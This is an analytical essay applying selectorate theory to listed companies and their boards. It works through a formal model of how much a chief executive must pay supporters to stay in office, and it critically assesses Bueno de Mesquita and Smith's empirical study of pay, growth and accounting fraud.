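# Selectorate theory applied to corporations, boards and frontier AI companies

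## What is a winning coalition, and who chooses the head of a company?

Selectorate theory is a political science account of how leaders stay in office. It assumes that leaders want above all to keep their jobs, and it explains much of what they do, from taxation to bribery to road-building, by how many people have a say in choosing the leader and how many of those people the leader needs as supporters to stay in office. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out the theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith retold it for general readers in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011). Most of their examples are governments, but they meant the theory to apply to any organisation with a leader. One can therefore use it to ask who could remove the head of a company, including one that develops the most capable AI models.

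### The people a leader needs

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2024) observe in *Holding On To Power*, an extract from the *Handbook*, that no leader rules alone, not even Louis XIV. They divide the people around a leader into three nested groups. The nominal selectorate, or interchangeables, is everyone with a legal say in choosing the leader. The real selectorate, or influentials, is the smaller group that actually chooses the leader. The winning coalition, or essentials, is the still smaller group of supporters the leader needs to stay in office.

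S usually stands for the selectorate and W for the winning coalition, and each letter also stands for the number of people in the group. A second condition for belonging to S is having some chance of joining W, and *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines the selectorate as the citizens who have that chance. Almost any Soviet citizen qualified, because the party could in principle promote them to replace a disloyal official. The chance was tiny, but officials knew they could be replaced this way.

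In the United States, the selectorate and the winning coalition are both large. Every adult citizen may vote, and a president needs tens of millions of votes, though well short of a majority if they fall in the right states. In North Korea everybody votes too, but selectorate theorists put the winning coalition at a couple of hundred people at most, and they call this kind of state a rigged-election autocracy. In Saudi Arabia both groups are small, as they generally are in monarchies and military juntas, because only the royal family and a few important merchants and clerics have any say.

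A leader rewards supporters with private goods and public goods. Private goods, such as government contracts, smuggling licences and protection from the law, go only to members of the coalition. Public goods, such as courts, schools and national defence, reach everyone. The size of the winning coalition, W, determines which kind is the better use of the leader's money. With 100 million dollars to spend, a ruler who needs the support of ten generals can give each of them ten million, which is worth more to a general than any school. If the ruler instead needs ten million voters, the same money comes to only ten dollars each, so it is better spent on something they can all use. According to the theory, leaders with large coalitions provide public goods because this keeps them in office, so they don't need to be virtuous.

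The size of W relative to S then determines how much the leader must spend in total. A rival trying to win over a member of the coalition can offer up to the whole treasury today, but can't convincingly promise to keep the defector on afterwards, because a new leader soon finds out whom he trusts and rebuilds the coalition around them. Fidel Castro appointed 21 ministers in January 1959, just after his revolution. Twelve had resigned or lost their posts by the end of the year, and four more did so in 1960.

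The would-be defector must therefore guess the odds of a place in the next coalition. The theory puts those odds at roughly W out of S, assuming that nobody knows a new leader's preferences in advance and any member of the selectorate might do as well as any other. If a leader needs ten people from a pool of twenty, a defector has an even chance of surviving the change, and the incumbent must pay a lot to keep people loyal. If the leader needs ten from a pool of ten thousand, the odds are one in a thousand. The defector can then expect little from the rival beyond the first payment, so a modest but steady income from the incumbent is worth more. In selectorate theory, this pull towards the incumbent is the loyalty norm. It is strong in North Korea and weak in the United States. It is also weak in Saudi Arabia, where a prince with few possible substitutes can hold out for more.

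A leader can freely use whatever resources remain after paying enough to stay in office. These discretionary resources are largest where the winning coalition (W) is small and the selectorate (S) is large. The theory doesn't predict how leaders will use them. Some rulers send the money to Swiss bank accounts. Lee Kuan Yew spent his on public works that made Singapore rich, and Kwame Nkrumah spent his on an industrial programme in Ghana that failed. With a small coalition, the results therefore depend heavily on who the leader is and how good the leader's ideas are.

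People in different positions therefore want different institutions. A leader wants a small coalition and a large pool of possible replacements. Louis XIV enlarged the pool by opening the officer corps and the administration to newcomers, which showed the old nobles at Versailles that they could be replaced. Coalition members dislike being so replaceable, so they prefer a small coalition with a small selectorate or, failing that, a large coalition with a large selectorate. Everybody outside the coalition wants it to grow, because leaders with larger coalitions provide more public goods.

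The cross-country comparisons offered as evidence for this argument have drawn criticism. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) accept that the argument is intuitively appealing but object that the statistical technique in the 2003 book omits necessary variables, which biases the results. The logic about replaceable supporters may still be right, but it has less evidence behind it than the confident tone of the *Handbook* suggests.

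### How a company gets its leader

A listed company is one whose shares anyone can buy on a stock exchange. Its shareholders elect a board of directors, normally with one vote per share. The board appoints the chief executive, sets the terms of the job and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders don't vote directly on the chief executive, so they exercise their power over that person through the board.

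Formally, this is a short chain of accountability, but the elections are rarely contested. The board usually nominates exactly as many candidates as there are seats, and shareholders vote for or against each one, mostly by proxy, which means sending in their instructions before the meeting. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026), written for the Conference Board, a business research group, covers the first half of 2026. Nominees received just over 95% of the votes on average across the Russell 3000, an index of roughly the three thousand largest US listed companies, and 96.3% in the S&P 500, which covers the biggest firms. Only 50 directors in the Russell 3000 got less than half. Shareholders also vote separately on executives' pay. These votes are advisory in the United States, and 19 of 2,179 such proposals failed.

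A dissatisfied shareholder can put up rival candidates and campaign for them in a proxy contest. There were 36 proxy contests in the same six months, two of them at S&P 500 companies. Only four sought control of the board, and most of the rest sought a few seats. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore point out that these counts miss some of the pressure on boards, because investors also complain in private and settle before a vote. Still, the chief executive of a very large American company has little reason to expect an open electoral challenge in any given year.

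Institutions hold most of the votes. According to the OECD's *Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship* (2025), asset managers, the firms that invest other people's savings, held 65% of US listed shares in 2024 and 59% of British ones. Three of them, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, run index funds that own shares in nearly every listed company. *How Institutional Investors Have Changed Governance Mechanisms Around The World* (Giné, 2025) reports that the three rank among the five largest shareholders in 90% of S&P 500 companies.

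Differences in turnout further increase institutions' share of the vote. Broadridge's *ProxyPulse* (2025) covers shares held through the brokers and custodian banks for which Broadridge, a voting-services company, processes ballots. Institutions owned 71% of those shares and voted 76.6% of what they owned, while individuals owned 29% and voted 28% of theirs. Institutions therefore cast about 87% of the votes, leaving about 13% for the millions of people who own shares directly. Large institutions' control over how their shares are voted may be weakening slightly, as nearly 400 funds with $1.8 trillion under management now let their own investors have a say in how the fund votes, up from eight funds in 2023.

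Executives take much of their pay in shares or in options to buy them. The shares usually vest over time, becoming the executive's property in stages, after some years of service or on reaching a performance target. Unvested shares work rather like the steady income in the theory, because an executive who leaves early generally forfeits them. Awards with very long horizons are uncommon for chief executives, although Mondaq's *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) describes some support for them among investors surveyed in 2025 by ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on voting.

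### Companies as rigged-election autocracies

*The Political Economy of Corporate Fraud* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2004) was an early application of selectorate theory to companies. It describes the sizes of the selectorate (S) and the winning coalition (W) as the two dimensions of any organisation's governance, and builds a formal model of a firm on them. In a Harvard talk that Growth Lab published as *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita said again that the theory covers all organisations, and described shareholders, like citizens, as a nominal selectorate.

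The distinction between private and public goods applies fairly easily to companies. The private goods are directors' fees, executive salaries, perquisites and special share grants. The public goods are dividends and growth in the share price, which benefit every shareholder in proportion to the shares they hold. The 2004 paper acknowledges that these are not public goods in the strict economic sense, because money paid as a dividend on one share can't be paid on another. They count as public goods in the theory because the chief executive can't give them to friends and withhold them from other shareholders. Pay in shares has features of both, since only a chosen few receive it but its value rises and falls with that of everyone's shares.

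The best-known version of the argument dates from October 2011, when public anger at bankers' bonuses was still high. In *Why Big Corporations are Like Rigged Election Autocracies*, a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2011) argued that a chief executive keeps the job by satisfying senior executives, board members and possibly a few large institutional investors. This was their explanation for why banks that had needed public rescue kept paying large sums to insiders. Small shareholders and the public cannot remove the chief executive, so their anger does not threaten the chief executive's position. A big listed company therefore has millions of people with a nominal say and a handful who matter, as in North Korea or the old Soviet Union.

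According to the *Handbook*, the essential people in most listed companies often number no more than 10 to 15, chiefly the directors and a few senior managers. Board sizes are consistent with this. The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart counted 5,204 directors in the S&P 500, or about ten per company, with fewer than one newcomer per board in a year, as summarised in *Board Refreshment Slows Among S&P 500 Companies* (2026). In a group this small, replacing one or two members can shift the balance, so a chief executive has good reason to care who fills each vacancy. Directors include the company's own managers, friends and relatives of the chief executive, and outsiders. On average, outsiders tend to bring better returns for shareholders and more danger for the chief executive.

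Most shareholders can only vote for or against the board's candidates, much as Soviet voters could generally only vote for or against the party's. But "rigged" is a harsh word for corporate elections, because nobody falsifies the count, and a shareholder with enough money and patience may lawfully run a rival slate and sometimes wins. Shareholders can also sell their shares, which is far easier than emigrating from an autocracy.

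The corporate analogy is weaker for the selectorate than for the winning coalition. Millions of shareholders have a legal say, but the loyalty norm depends on how easily a leader can replace a supporter, and someone with fifty shares in a retirement account has no realistic path to the boardroom. New directors come from a much narrower group: 37% of those who joined S&P 500 boards in 2026 were chief executives. The pool of plausible substitutes is probably in the thousands. That is still very large beside a board of ten, so the prediction that small rewards can secure loyalty still holds, but a ratio that counts millions of shareholders exaggerates how easily a director can be replaced.

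It is also unclear whether the big fund managers belong in the winning coalition, so the 2011 post's "possibly" seems right. If the three largest jointly opposed a chief executive, few boards would resist for long, which suggests that they belong. But they support almost every nominee almost every year and receive few of the private rewards that coalition members are supposed to get, so they look more like influentials who seldom use their influence.

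Large individual owners also complicate the count, because one can count a coalition by people or by shares. At Hewlett-Packard, the theory's main corporate example, the founders' families held so much stock that a board of about a dozen people represented a large part of the company's ownership. Such directors gain far more from a rising share price than from a bigger fee, so a chief executive can't buy their loyalty with perks.

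## What does the theory predict about how a chief executive stays in office?

In their 2004 paper on corporate fraud, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use a formal model of a company to work out the least a chief executive can pay her coalition without losing her job. The model treats all possible supporters as alike, although large owners such as the Hewlett-Packard families are hard to win over with fees.

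Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that managers want first of all to keep their jobs, partly because they value a long stream of income over a quick gain and partly because they like being in charge. Economists usually study managers' behavior through principal-agent theory, which deals with conflicts between a firm's owners and the managers they hire. In its standard version, managers enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense unless something restrains them. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, the chief executive gets a fixed benefit from staying in office, plus any resources she doesn't give away, but gets nothing if a rival replaces her. How much she can keep therefore depends on how much she must give away to stay.

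### The budget

The company has resources R to allocate in each period, which one can think of as a year. The chief executive gives an amount g of private goods to each of the W members of her coalition. She also provides an amount x of public goods, such as dividends and share-price growth, at a price of p per unit. She can't spend more than the company has:

gW + px ≤ R

Each extra coalition member costs the chief executive another g in private goods, while public goods cost the same however large the coalition is. So W, the coalition's size, acts as the price of private goods.

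V(x, g) is a coalition member's satisfaction, which rises with both public goods (x) and private goods (g), though each extra unit adds less than the one before. For any given total, members are most satisfied when the last dollar spent on public goods adds as much satisfaction as the last dollar spent on private goods. In symbols, W·Vx = p·Vg, where Vx and Vg are the gains from one more unit of x and of g. If W rises, private goods become more expensive and the best mix contains more dividends and growth, as with the ruler who needs ten million voters instead of ten generals.

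The budget only roughly describes a real company. A board can decide to pay a dividend, but it can't buy a rise in the share price at a known cost. The model also fixes R in advance, though a company that spends heavily on insiders will probably earn less later. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note that when resources can vary, they grow with W, which would make shareholders' gain from a larger coalition bigger than the simple model implies.

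### What a rival can promise

Every year a new rival appears, and he and the chief executive each announce a coalition and a set of rewards. The rival wins if fewer than W members of the chief executive's coalition stay with her and he has W supporters of his own. She has no reason to reward more than W supporters, so a single defection leaves her with too few. The rival therefore has to tempt only one insider, and can fill the other places with people from outside her coalition, who get no private goods from her and have nothing to lose by switching.

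The challenger has no reason to hold anything back in his first year, so he offers to spend all of R on the mix that members like best. From the second year he is the incumbent and will spend only m, the least that keeps him in office.

The defector also may not be among those who receive that spending. In the model, each leader has affinities, meaning personal likes and dislikes among possible supporters. A rival's affinities are unknown, with every ranking equally likely, until he takes office and fills his coalition with the W people he likes best. The defector therefore has a W/S chance of keeping a place in the coalition.

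The sitting chief executive's coalition already consists of her W favourites, so she has nobody she would rather put in their place, and they can believe her when she promises to keep them. The rival may make the same promise sincerely, but he will have a reason to break it as soon as he finds W people he prefers. The argument doesn't assume that she is more honest or generous than he is.

### What keeps a member loyal

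A coalition member's satisfaction is v(m) when the leader spends m in the best mix of public and private goods. Someone outside the coalition gets only the public part of that spending, and their satisfaction is u(m). A director who loses a board seat can still hold shares, so u(m) is more than zero.

The model also uses a discount factor, δ, which measures how much people value next year's rewards relative to this year's. If δ is 0.9, a reward next year is worth 90% of the same reward today. The same reward every year for ever, starting this year, is worth ten times a single reward today, and the later years account for nine of those ten. In general, the later years are worth δ/(1 − δ) times a single reward today.

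A member stays loyal as long as

v(m)/(1 − δ) ≥ v(R) + (δ/(1 − δ)) × [(W/S)·v(m) + (1 − W/S)·u(m)]

The left side is the value of staying with the incumbent for good. The right side is the rival's one year of generosity, followed by a W/S chance of being an insider and a much larger chance of being an outsider. The chief executive wants to spend as little as she can, so she chooses the m that makes the two sides equal. Rearranging the terms shows what a defector is weighing up:

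v(R) − v(m) = (δ/(1 − δ)) × (1 − W/S) × (v(m) − u(m))

The left side is what a defector gains this year. The right side is the expected loss in later years, which is the weight on those years times the chance of exclusion times the yearly cost of exclusion. This comparison expresses the loyalty norm, which weakens if people care little about the future, if they would probably keep their places under the rival, or if insiders get little that outsiders don't.

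### A worked example

The model has no specific form for V, so a numerical example has to assume one. This example uses V = √x + √g. Square roots are convenient because they rise more slowly as x and g grow, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) used them for the examples in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. The numbers are illustrative, and none comes from measuring a company.

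With this V, the best mix always devotes a share p/(W + p) of spending to private goods. The same fraction of an insider's satisfaction comes from private goods, so it also measures how much exclusion would hurt. Satisfaction grows with the square root of spending, which means that v(m)/v(R) equals √(m/R). Putting both facts into the loyalty condition gives the share of the company's resources that the chief executive must spend to stay in office:

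m/R = 1 / [1 + (δ/(1 − δ)) × (1 − W/S) × p/(W + p)]²

Suppose R is $100 million, δ is 0.9, p is 12 and S is 1,000. Let W also be 12, about the number of officers and directors in the typical firm that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith sampled in 2004. The term in square brackets is then 1 + 9 × 0.988 × 0.5, or about 5.45, and its square is about 29.7. The chief executive therefore needs to spend only 3.4% of the company's resources, or $3.4 million. Half goes to public goods, and the other half gives each of the twelve coalition members about $140,000 a year.

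The rival, who spends everything, can offer each of them about $4.2 million in private goods. They turn him down all the same. Staying is worth about 7.5 units of satisfaction, and so is leaving, with 4.1 units from the first year and 3.4 from all the years that follow. (The model supposes that members who are exactly indifferent stay.)

Readers may well doubt that a director would refuse $4.2 million for $140,000 a year, which is worth only $1.4 million in total at the same discount rate. Much of this result comes from the square root, which makes the rival's large payment worth far less to the director than its size suggests. If members valued a second million almost as much as the first, the chief executive would have to spend about 18% of the company's resources instead of 3.4%. Other inputs matter as much. Setting δ at 0.5 raises the 3.4% to 45%, and setting p at 1 raises it to 35%.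 The percentages are therefore useful for comparing arrangements, but not for estimating what any actual chief executive must pay.

The table varies W and S and keeps δ at 0.9, p at 12 and R at $100 million.

| Coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | Share of resources spent to stay in office | Private goods as a share of that spending | Private goods per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 9.5% | 50% | $394,000 |
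| 12 | 1,000 | 3.4% | 50% | $140,000 |
| 12 | 1,000,000 | 3.3% | 50% | $138,000 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 4.1% | 44% | $121,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 29% | 11% | $31,000 |

### What changes with W and S

A larger coalition costs the chief executive more and shifts her spending toward public goods. Going from 12 members to 100 raises spending on public goods from $1.7 million to $25.6 million. Spending on private goods also rises, from $1.7 million to $3.1 million, but each member gets less than a quarter of what a member got before. The theory predicts that private goods make up a smaller share of spending as the coalition grows, though the total amount spent on them may still rise.

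A larger selectorate strengthens the loyalty norm, so the chief executive can keep members while paying them less. With a pool of 24, a member can expect to be kept half the time, and the chief executive must pay nearly three times as much as with a pool of 1,000. The effect almost disappears above 1,000, and going from there to a million saves her less than a tenth of a percentage point of R. These predictions are therefore almost the same whether the selectorate is the few thousand people who might plausibly join a board or the millions who own shares, but they change a good deal if it is only a few dozen people.

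Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measure a chief executive's job security by R − m, the amount left over after she rewards her supporters. She can top up those rewards after a bad year only if she wasn't already spending most of what she had. They reason that a chief executive with a large W or a small S has the most to fear from poor results and so the strongest motive to conceal them. This is their explanation for accounting fraud, which they tested on company records.

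Members of the coalition sometimes want it to grow. In the 2008 paper, their rewards first fall as W grows, because more people share the private goods, and then rise, because weaker loyalty forces the leader to spend more. The turning point depends heavily on the inputs. It comes at 377 members in that paper's example of a state, but at about seven in the company illustration above, where S is 1,000. In that illustration, the members of a board of twelve would do slightly better if the chief executive had to satisfy fifteen people.

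The leader always prefers a smaller coalition, so she has a reason to be secretive. A member who knows that he is the leader's least favourite will defect as soon as he suspects that she means to cut the numbers. If nobody knows the ranking, members still oppose a purge on average, because those removed would lose more than the survivors would gain. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that a leader has to carry out a purge before anyone can react. Their example is Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq on 16 July 1979 and six days later called the leading figures of the government to a meeting, where he read out the names of 68 supposed plotters one at a time. Guards led them out, those who remained cheered, and the regime later executed 22 of the accused. A chief executive who wants a smaller board has far milder methods, but by the same logic she should avoid letting any director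 work out who would go first.

### Does one defection bring a leader down?

Boards usually decide by majority, so a chief executive can normally survive one director changing sides. On a board of twelve, dismissing her takes seven votes, so the support of six directors is enough to keep her in office. Setting W at six in the illustration lowers what she must spend to stay in office to about 2.1% of resources and raises the private share to two-thirds, which makes the company look even more like an autocracy.

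A chief executive might still want more than the W supporters she needs. In the model, a rival must assemble W supporters of his own as well as break up the incumbent's coalition, a rule that resembles the constructive vote of no confidence in some parliaments. A company board can dismiss a chief executive before it has found a successor. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) dropped the requirement that a rival assemble his own coalition. They found that leaders may then recruit more than W people, so that a rival has to persuade several of them to defect at once. The effects of W and S on spending remain much the same.

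The theory's predictions hold only if W is no more than about half of S, or exactly (S + 1)/2, a condition set out in the 2002 paper. Above that limit, a rival needs so many supporters that the incumbent does better by denying them to him than by holding a full coalition of her own. If S is 24 and W is 18, for example, she needs only seven loyal people to leave the rival one short. Raising W further makes her safer and shifts her spending towards private goods, the opposite of the usual result. According to the paper, such systems are rare among states. Most listed companies are nowhere near the limit, but a closely held firm that requires a large majority of a small group to remove its head could reach it. The case of 12 out of 24 in the table is only just within the limit. The company model of 2004 requires only that W be smaller than S, so anyone applying it to a firm with very few owners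 should check the stricter 2002 condition first.

### Are supporters interchangeable?

A coalition member's chance of keeping a place under a rival is W/S only if every member of the selectorate is equally useful to a leader. Someone with rare skills or a large block of votes is in a stronger position, since a rival would want that person too. If that person's chance is close to one, the loyalty norm has almost no effect, and the chief executive must pay them nearly what the rival could offer. In a model of this problem by Mingxing Liu and co-authors, dictators have to tolerate threatening lieutenants because the lieutenants, who use the time to build up their own power, are good at handling crises that might destroy the regime. Researchers whom an AI company can't easily replace may be in a similar position.

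Personal attachment can reduce the rewards a leader needs to give her supporters. In the 2002 version of the model, affinity is something supporters feel, and it covers anything from friendship to shared ideology. That version keeps affinity small so that rewards decide the outcome, but notes that if it is strong enough, a leader can hold her coalition without giving it anything. The 2004 company model uses affinity only to break ties. It will therefore overstate the rewards a chief executive has to give directors who are her friends, or employees who believe in what she is doing.

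### Does the incumbent always survive?

In equilibrium the chief executive never loses her job, because she knows what the rival can offer and always matches it. The model can therefore explain what she does to avoid dismissal but can't predict when a board will dismiss her, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith acknowledge in a footnote. An equilibrium with no dismissals is still a reasonable approximation of corporate life. They cite a 1988 estimate by the economist Michael Weisbach that only 6.1% of chief executives lost their jobs even among the tenth of firms with the worst share returns. But because dismissal never happens in the model, the link between R − m and job security comes from outside it. The link rests on the sensible assumption that a leader with more to spare would survive a shock better.

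*Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2017) extends the theory to include the shocks of illness, economic downturns and falling revenue, as well as the threat of coups and rebellions. It examines which responses best help a leader survive each of them.

### What if supporters are unsure of the incumbent too?

The model so far assumes that members of the chief executive's coalition are certain of their places. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, objects that autocrats from Stalin to Kim Jong-un have regularly turned on their closest supporters. She compares the original model with one in which supporters are as unsure of their places under the incumbent as under the rival. They then discount both leaders' promises equally, so the incumbent has to match everything the rival can offer and has nothing left to keep. The difference between the two models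 shrinks as the size of the coalition, W, grows, because private goods then matter less.

Her algebra supports this conclusion, but her numerical example has an error. With the parameters she lists, the goods that the insecure coalition receives would cost about 136,000 units, more than the revenue of about 124,000. Solving her equations with the same parameters gives a leader who keeps about 23% of revenue when supporters feel secure and none when they don't, so the direction of her result still holds.

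Zeilberger notes that real cases lie between her two extremes. To apply the company illustration to these cases, the 1 in (1 − W/S) becomes the chance that a current member will still have a place under the incumbent in any later year. With W at 12 and S at 1,000, the chief executive must spend 3.4% of resources if a place is certain, 4.0% if the chance is 90%, and 9.8% if it is 50%. She needs to spend about half only when the chance falls to 10%. Even an unreliable chief executive can keep most of her advantage, because a rival's promise is worth only a 1.2% chance of a place. Zeilberger's result is therefore right at the extreme, but where the pool of substitutes is large, supporters have to be very insecure before the leader's spare resources vanish.

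One of her corollaries is that insiders can gain from instability. A leader who often purges must pay the survivors more, so members who expect to survive may tolerate a purge or even stir up trouble. This is in tension with the 2008 finding that members oppose purges on average, though both can be true if members differ in how safe they feel. For companies, the corollary suggests that a chief executive known for dismissing deputies should have to pay the remaining ones more than a chief executive who rarely does so.

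*Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) starts from the same uncertainty but has the leader learn her affinities gradually. Each year she has some chance of recognising any supporter she dislikes or distrusts, and she replaces the ones she recognises. Suppose she likes half her coalition at the start and has a 30% chance each year of recognising each of the others. A supporter's risk of losing a place is then 15% in the first year, about 4% in the sixth and under 1% in the eleventh. As the risk falls, supporters value their places more, so she can give them less and is harder to remove. Private goods also become a larger part of what she gives, because loyal supporters will put down a revolt and she has less need to keep the public content.

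That last step has no close equivalent in a company, where unhappy shareholders mostly sell. The rest carries over fairly easily, and it differs from the 2004 model, in which a leader needs the same rewards every year to keep supporters loyal. A new chief executive should have to treat her board and senior managers generously, while one who has been in the post for a decade should be able to offer less and be safer. Melnick and his co-authors tested their predictions on 165 countries between 1970 and 2019, but not on companies. They report that rewards decline with time in office, but that the effect is small compared with that of coalition size.

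## Do company records bear the predictions out?

Melnick and his co-authors tested the theory on countries, so the main evidence for companies is still the 2004 paper in which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith set out the company model and used it to study pay, growth and accounting scandals at several hundred American firms. Most of their results are in the direction the theory predicts, and their fraud forecasts look very accurate. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because of how they built the sample and partly because it is hard for outsiders to count a chief executive's essential supporters.

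### Counting a coalition from public filings

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith drew 372 listed US firms at random. They added 91 firms that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, had investigated for misstatements in their financial reports between 1989 and 2001. The sample had complete data for 1,395 firm-years (one company in one year). In 141 of them, the SEC later alleged fraud in the company's accounts for one of the following two years.

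Companies don't publish the size of the winning coalition (W) or the selectorate (S), so the paper relies on stand-ins. For W it uses three counts:

- officers and directors, who averaged 12.5 per firm and ranged from 2 to 31
- officers who received stock options, who averaged 2.6
- external directors, meaning directors who don't work for the company, who averaged about 6

Some officers and directors simply do a job for a salary, so Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use the number of officers with options to try to identify those who matter politically. They think external directors are less likely than executives to be essential, so for a given total of officers and directors, they treat more external directors as a sign of a smaller coalition.

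The simplest measure of S is the logarithm of the number of shares. If a company issued only 100 shares, a new chief executive would have at most 100 owners to choose from, and an insider would have about a 12% chance of a place on the board. If a million people each held one share, the chance would be negligible. In practice, small shareholders almost never reach a board, so the paper also measures how concentrated ownership is among the largest shareholder, institutions and insiders.

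The paper treats salaries, fees and other compensation for the directors and the five top executives as private goods. It treats dividends plus market capitalisation (the total value of the company's shares) as public goods.

### Pay and growth

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith first tested whether private goods make up a smaller share of rewards in larger coalitions, using firms with no fraud allegation in the same year or the next two. Private goods made up about 4% of rewards in the average firm. They estimate that three more coalition members would lower this share to about 3% and raise growth in market value by about 10%. Coalition size had no clear effect on dividends, but the theory doesn't predict whether a company will reward its shareholders through dividends or growth.

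The estimates for "three more members" add together the effects of three more officers and directors and three more officers with options. Three extra officers and directors without options would lower the private share by only about 0.2 percentage points, too small an effect to distinguish from zero. Nearly four-fifths of the fall comes from the officers with options. But the paper records options separately as a count, and its private total doesn't appear to include their value. If so, a firm that pays its officers in options instead of cash will seem to give insiders less, whatever the size of its coalition.

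Company size may also explain some of the apparent effect of W. Bigger companies have more officers, and the pay of their top few people is a smaller fraction of the company's value. The regression adjusts for the number of shares but not for sales or assets.

The growth result is suspiciously large, since it is hard to believe that three more senior people and three more option grants would add 10% to a company's value in a single year. Much of the causation seems more likely to run the other way, because a company that is doing well appoints more officers and gives more of them options.

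One way to deal with such differences is to compare each company only with itself over time, using firm fixed effects. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report in a footnote that this weakens their results. They argue that the average firm appears for only 3.2 years and that coalitions barely change in that time. This is a fair point, since the test could easily miss a real effect, but the findings still rest on comparisons between companies that differ in many ways besides W.

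They also point to indirect evidence from share prices. Shares with votes usually cost more than shares that carry only dividend rights. This premium is small in the United States but was 82% in a 1994 estimate for Italy. They interpret it as what investors pay for a chance to join the coalition and receive private goods. However, principal-agent theory also predicts a premium, since a controlling owner can extract benefits that other shareholders don't get.

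The sample also covers only the low end of the theory's range of coalition sizes. The business organisations with the largest coalitions are probably partnerships, such as the big accounting firms, where W can be in the thousands. But partnerships don't file the reports the study needed. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that this narrow range makes their test harder to pass, because they have to detect the effects of small changes in W.

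### Fraud as a way to keep a job

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect more fraud where the coalition is large, because the chief executive's job is less safe. A company can support its share price by misreporting sales and costs, which outsiders can't easily check, but it needs real cash to pay dividends and salaries. A company about to commit fraud should therefore show normal growth in market value but unusually low dividends and pay.

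To test this, they used the firms without allegations to estimate the results to expect from each company's governance, then compared the other firms with those estimates. Firms in or near a year of alleged fraud gave private goods worth about 0.8 percentage points less than expected, a large gap when the average is under 4%. Their dividends were also lower than expected, but their growth in market value was statistically no different from that of other firms. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that executives usually commit accounting fraud to save their jobs rather than out of greed, though they accept that the scandal at the conglomerate Tyco is hard to explain without greed.

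The evidence for underpayment is flawed because both shortfalls are fractions of a total that consists almost entirely of market capitalisation, which false accounts inflate. If executives' pay stays the same while a fraud doubles the share price, their pay as a fraction of the total falls by about half, and they look underpaid. The comparison includes years in which the alleged fraud was already under way. Even before a fraud starts, investors may value a fashionable company so highly that its pay and dividends look small. The measure also leaves out what executives earn by selling their shares at the inflated price, which is what people who blame greed usually have in mind.

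The paper's fuller statistical model includes all the measures of W, S and rewards together. In that model, larger perquisites are associated with a higher risk of fraud when the private share is held constant. This fits poorly with the claim that executives who cheat are underpaid.

That model gives some support to the prediction about W. Each additional officer raises the odds of a later allegation by about 9%, or by about 18% if the officer receives options. Each additional external director lowers the odds by about 9%, even after allowing for the director's own addition to the total number of officers and directors. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith would say this is because outsiders indicate a smaller coalition and hence a safer chief executive.

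However, their own pay regressions suggest the opposite: more external directors go with a smaller private share, as the theory predicts if outsiders enlarge the coalition. In the *Handbook*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith link outsiders to better returns and riskier tenure, which also suggests a larger coalition. If outsiders do enlarge the coalition, the theory predicts more fraud on boards with many of them, but the data show less. Outside directors may simply look at the accounts more critically.

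The results for the selectorate are also mixed. A larger S should make fraud less likely, but doubling the number of shares raises the odds of an allegation by about 60%. Large companies have more shares and probably attract more attention from regulators, so this measure may reflect company size instead of S.

The results on ownership concentration fit the predictions better. The risk of fraud rises as ownership becomes more concentrated, which makes the selectorate (S) smaller, and then falls once concentration is very high. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that it falls because a chief executive who effectively owns the company has nobody to fear. This is plausible and agrees with earlier research on ownership, but it is not part of the formal model, in which a smaller selectorate always makes the leader less safe.

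They also use external directors' fees to infer the size of the coalition. Directors on token fees are outside the coalition, those on moderate fees are probably in it, and very large fees suggest that it is small. The risk of fraud should therefore rise with fees and then fall, but the estimated curve falls and then rises. Higher fees might instead reduce fraud by making directors more loyal, but then fees are a poor guide to the coalition's size, W.

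The results of the tests on states also depend on how the variables are measured. In an early draft of the criticism that Clarke and Stone later published, Clarke (2006) and his co-author repeated the cross-country analysis with measures they considered more appropriate, and again found no support for the theory.

### How good were the forecasts?

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also tried to forecast fraud. They fitted the model to the 1,140 firm-years before 1997 and used it to sort the 255 later ones into five risk categories. The table gives their results, along with an adjustment that the next paragraphs explain.

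| Risk category | Firm-years | Later allegation | Share with an allegation | Share if the true rate were 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 163 | 4 | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Low | 46 | 6 | 13% | 1.2% |
| Moderate | 16 | 2 | 12.5% | 1.1% |
| High | 17 | 6 | 35% | 4.1% |
| Highest | 13 | 11 | 85% | 30% |

The 85% in the highest category is only 11 of 13 firm-years. The sample also greatly overrepresents frauds, because the study included every known case but only a small random selection of other firms. About 11% of the later firm-years preceded an alleged fraud, and the rate among all listed companies must have been much lower. If it were 1%, there would be almost thirteen times as many honest firm-years per fraud as in the sample, and only about 30% of the highest category would go on to face an allegation.

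That would still be thirty times the average rate, and useful to an auditor. But an investor who took the 85% at face value would wrongly suspect many honest companies. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report risk categories instead of raw probabilities to allow for the oversampling, but this doesn't correct the percentages within the categories.

The ROC score is a better summary because it doesn't depend on how common fraud is. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen firm-year that preceded an alleged fraud than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The forecasts scored 0.88.

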